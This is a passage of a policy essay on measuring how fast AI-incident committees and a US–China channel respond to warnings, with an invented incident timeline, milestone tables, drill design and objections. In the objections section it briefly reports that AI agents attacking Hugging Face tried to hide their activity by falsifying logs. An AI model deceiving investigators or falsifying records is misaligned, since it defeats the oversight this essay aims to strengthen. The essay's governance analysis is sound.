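- 03:25: the fourth member joins the call. The phone numbers for two members were out of date.
- 03:50: the committee orders the cloud company to freeze the accounts. It decides to wait before warning the public and to review that choice at 09:30.
- 03:58: the cloud company freezes the accounts.
- 09:30: the committee reviews the public warning and decides against it, because nobody has found further copies. A member asks whether the three firms know about their passwords, and nobody has told them.
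- 09:40: staff finish phoning the three firms.

| Milestone | Time since logging | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | Met |
| Members convened | 1 hour 15 minutes | 45 minutes | Missed |
| Decision recorded | 1 hour 40 minutes | 90 minutes | Missed |
| Action begun | 1 hour 48 minutes | 2 hours | Met |
| Affected parties told | 7 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours | Missed |

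The committee took 100 minutes to decide but deliberated for only 25 of them. If it had convened within the 45-minute limit and still deliberated for 25 minutes, it would have decided within 70 minutes and met the decision limit too. An up-to-date phone list would therefore help more than pressure to deliberate faster.

The late calls to the three firms are the most serious failure, because for more than five hours after the freeze, anyone else who had the passwords could still have used them. The duty officer could have made those calls at 02:30, so the obvious remedy is a standing order to tell affected parties before the committee meets.

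The decision to wait on a public warning passes because the committee made it at the same time as the order to freeze the accounts, set a review less than six hours away, and held the review on time. If the members had missed the review, the public warning would have gone back to undecided at 09:30.

### Drills, timestamps and published results

A mechanism that handles only a few real warnings a year needs drills to test whether it would respond to the next one. It could reasonably run one unannounced drill a month on the hours clock, at random times including nights and weekends, and perhaps two a year on the days clock. For the months clock, organisers could give the committee old test results from a model it hasn't seen and allow it the usual 30 days. Around half the drills should be false alarms, so that members can't score well by always acting. The mechanism should publish drill results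 separately from real ones and avoid overstating a good run, since a mechanism that fails one time in four could still pass ten drills in a row.

The mechanism shouldn't control its own timestamps. A separate body, such as a national audit office, could run a server that logs warnings and decisions and keeps every original entry. The sender should also keep a copy of each warning and a record of when it was sent. The US–China channel has an advantage because each government could hold its own log. If one side's log shows a message sent at 14:00 and the other's shows it arriving at 17:00, the two governments would know to look for a fault or an altered record. Both should log in UTC to avoid the kind of confusion over dates that followed the Medicare breach.

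Averages and medians can hide the worst delays, so the committee should publish the slowest decision of each year on each clock, along with the cause of the delay and what the committee has changed since. If there are fewer than about ten warnings a year, listing every interval makes more sense than calculating a pass rate.

Each decision time also needs a paired record of decision quality. Within a month, two reviewers from outside the mechanism should read the log and answer a few questions separately:

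- Was the decision reasonable given what the members knew at the time?
- Did they consider a less drastic option?
- Did they record what new information would change their minds?
- Did the action go further, or last longer, than the warning justified?

The reviewers should answer before they learn how the incident turned out, because people tend to judge a decision by its result. In the invented case, they would probably approve of the freeze and criticise the silence towards the three firms. The benchmark should report their answers beside the times, along with how often the two reviewers disagreed. If a committee's decisions get faster but a smaller share of them are reasonable, the benchmark is doing harm and the limits need to change.

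### Objections

**Speed may worsen judgement.** A committee with 90 minutes may shut down a model that hospitals depend on because a tired analyst misread a log. The quality record would reveal that mistake only afterwards. The scorecard reduces the pressure somewhat, because an unsure committee can decide to wait for six hours and still meet the limit. In the Medicare case and the invented one, much of the time went on an unread message or missing members, and removing that delay wouldn't shorten deliberation. If a mechanism spends nearly all its time weighing evidence, according to its own logs, the objection is much stronger and the limits should be looser. It's also sensible to keep the shortest limits for steps that the committee can reverse, and to require a second discussion before any it can't.

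**Secrecy may prevent publication.** This is a serious problem for the US–China channel, where even the existence of a message could be sensitive. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. A national mechanism can publish times without the contents of the warnings, after a delay of perhaps a year, and let auditors with security clearance check the times against the full log. The US and Chinese governments may only be willing to share their channel's times with each other, which would help them find faults but give outsiders no reason to trust the channel. The case for publication is stronger where a body has emergency powers over companies, because the public has an interest in how it uses those powers.

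**There may be too few events.** A mechanism might go years without a real crisis, but warnings are much more common, and the scorecard can include every false alarm and near miss. If six national institutes used the same definitions, and each received four warnings a year and ran monthly drills, they would have 24 real intervals and 72 drill intervals to compare each year. That is still too few to detect small improvements, but enough to reveal a wrong phone number or an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. Those problems probably cause longer delays than anything a statistical test would find.

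**Outbreak targets may not transfer to AI.** The numbers in 7-1-7 don't, because they came mostly from the past speed of health systems, and AI has no comparable record. Detection dates will also be less reliable for AI incidents than for outbreaks. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can try to deceive investigators, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Private companies also control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, as Chatham House points out, whereas health workers can take samples from patients themselves. This is a good reason to begin with intervals that start when a warning arrives.

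The 7-1-7 method transfers to AI crises better than its time limits do. Officials can agree on definitions before an event, date each milestone and ask what caused the longest delay, as they would for a measles outbreak. The limits in the clock table are starting points based on a handful of incidents. After a year of drills, officials would know which ones the mechanism can meet. If it regularly misses one, they should ask how much harm the extra time would allow before they relax the limit.

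**A fast decision doesn't help if the body making it lacks the authority to act.** A committee that can only ask a company to stop might decide within an hour, but the company could refuse. The log would then show a short decision interval and no action. It should therefore also record whether the body ordered or requested each step, and whether the recipient complied. If companies often refuse or delay, the remedy is a change in the law rather than better drills.

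The US–China channel, as announced, is only for passing messages, so it would be unfair to score it on joint decisions that neither government has agreed to make. The two governments could instead agree that a named person will acknowledge any message within 15 minutes at any hour, and test this every month. Each government could then time its own decisions internally. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A drill could also measure the time from the first message to a reply from each leader's office.
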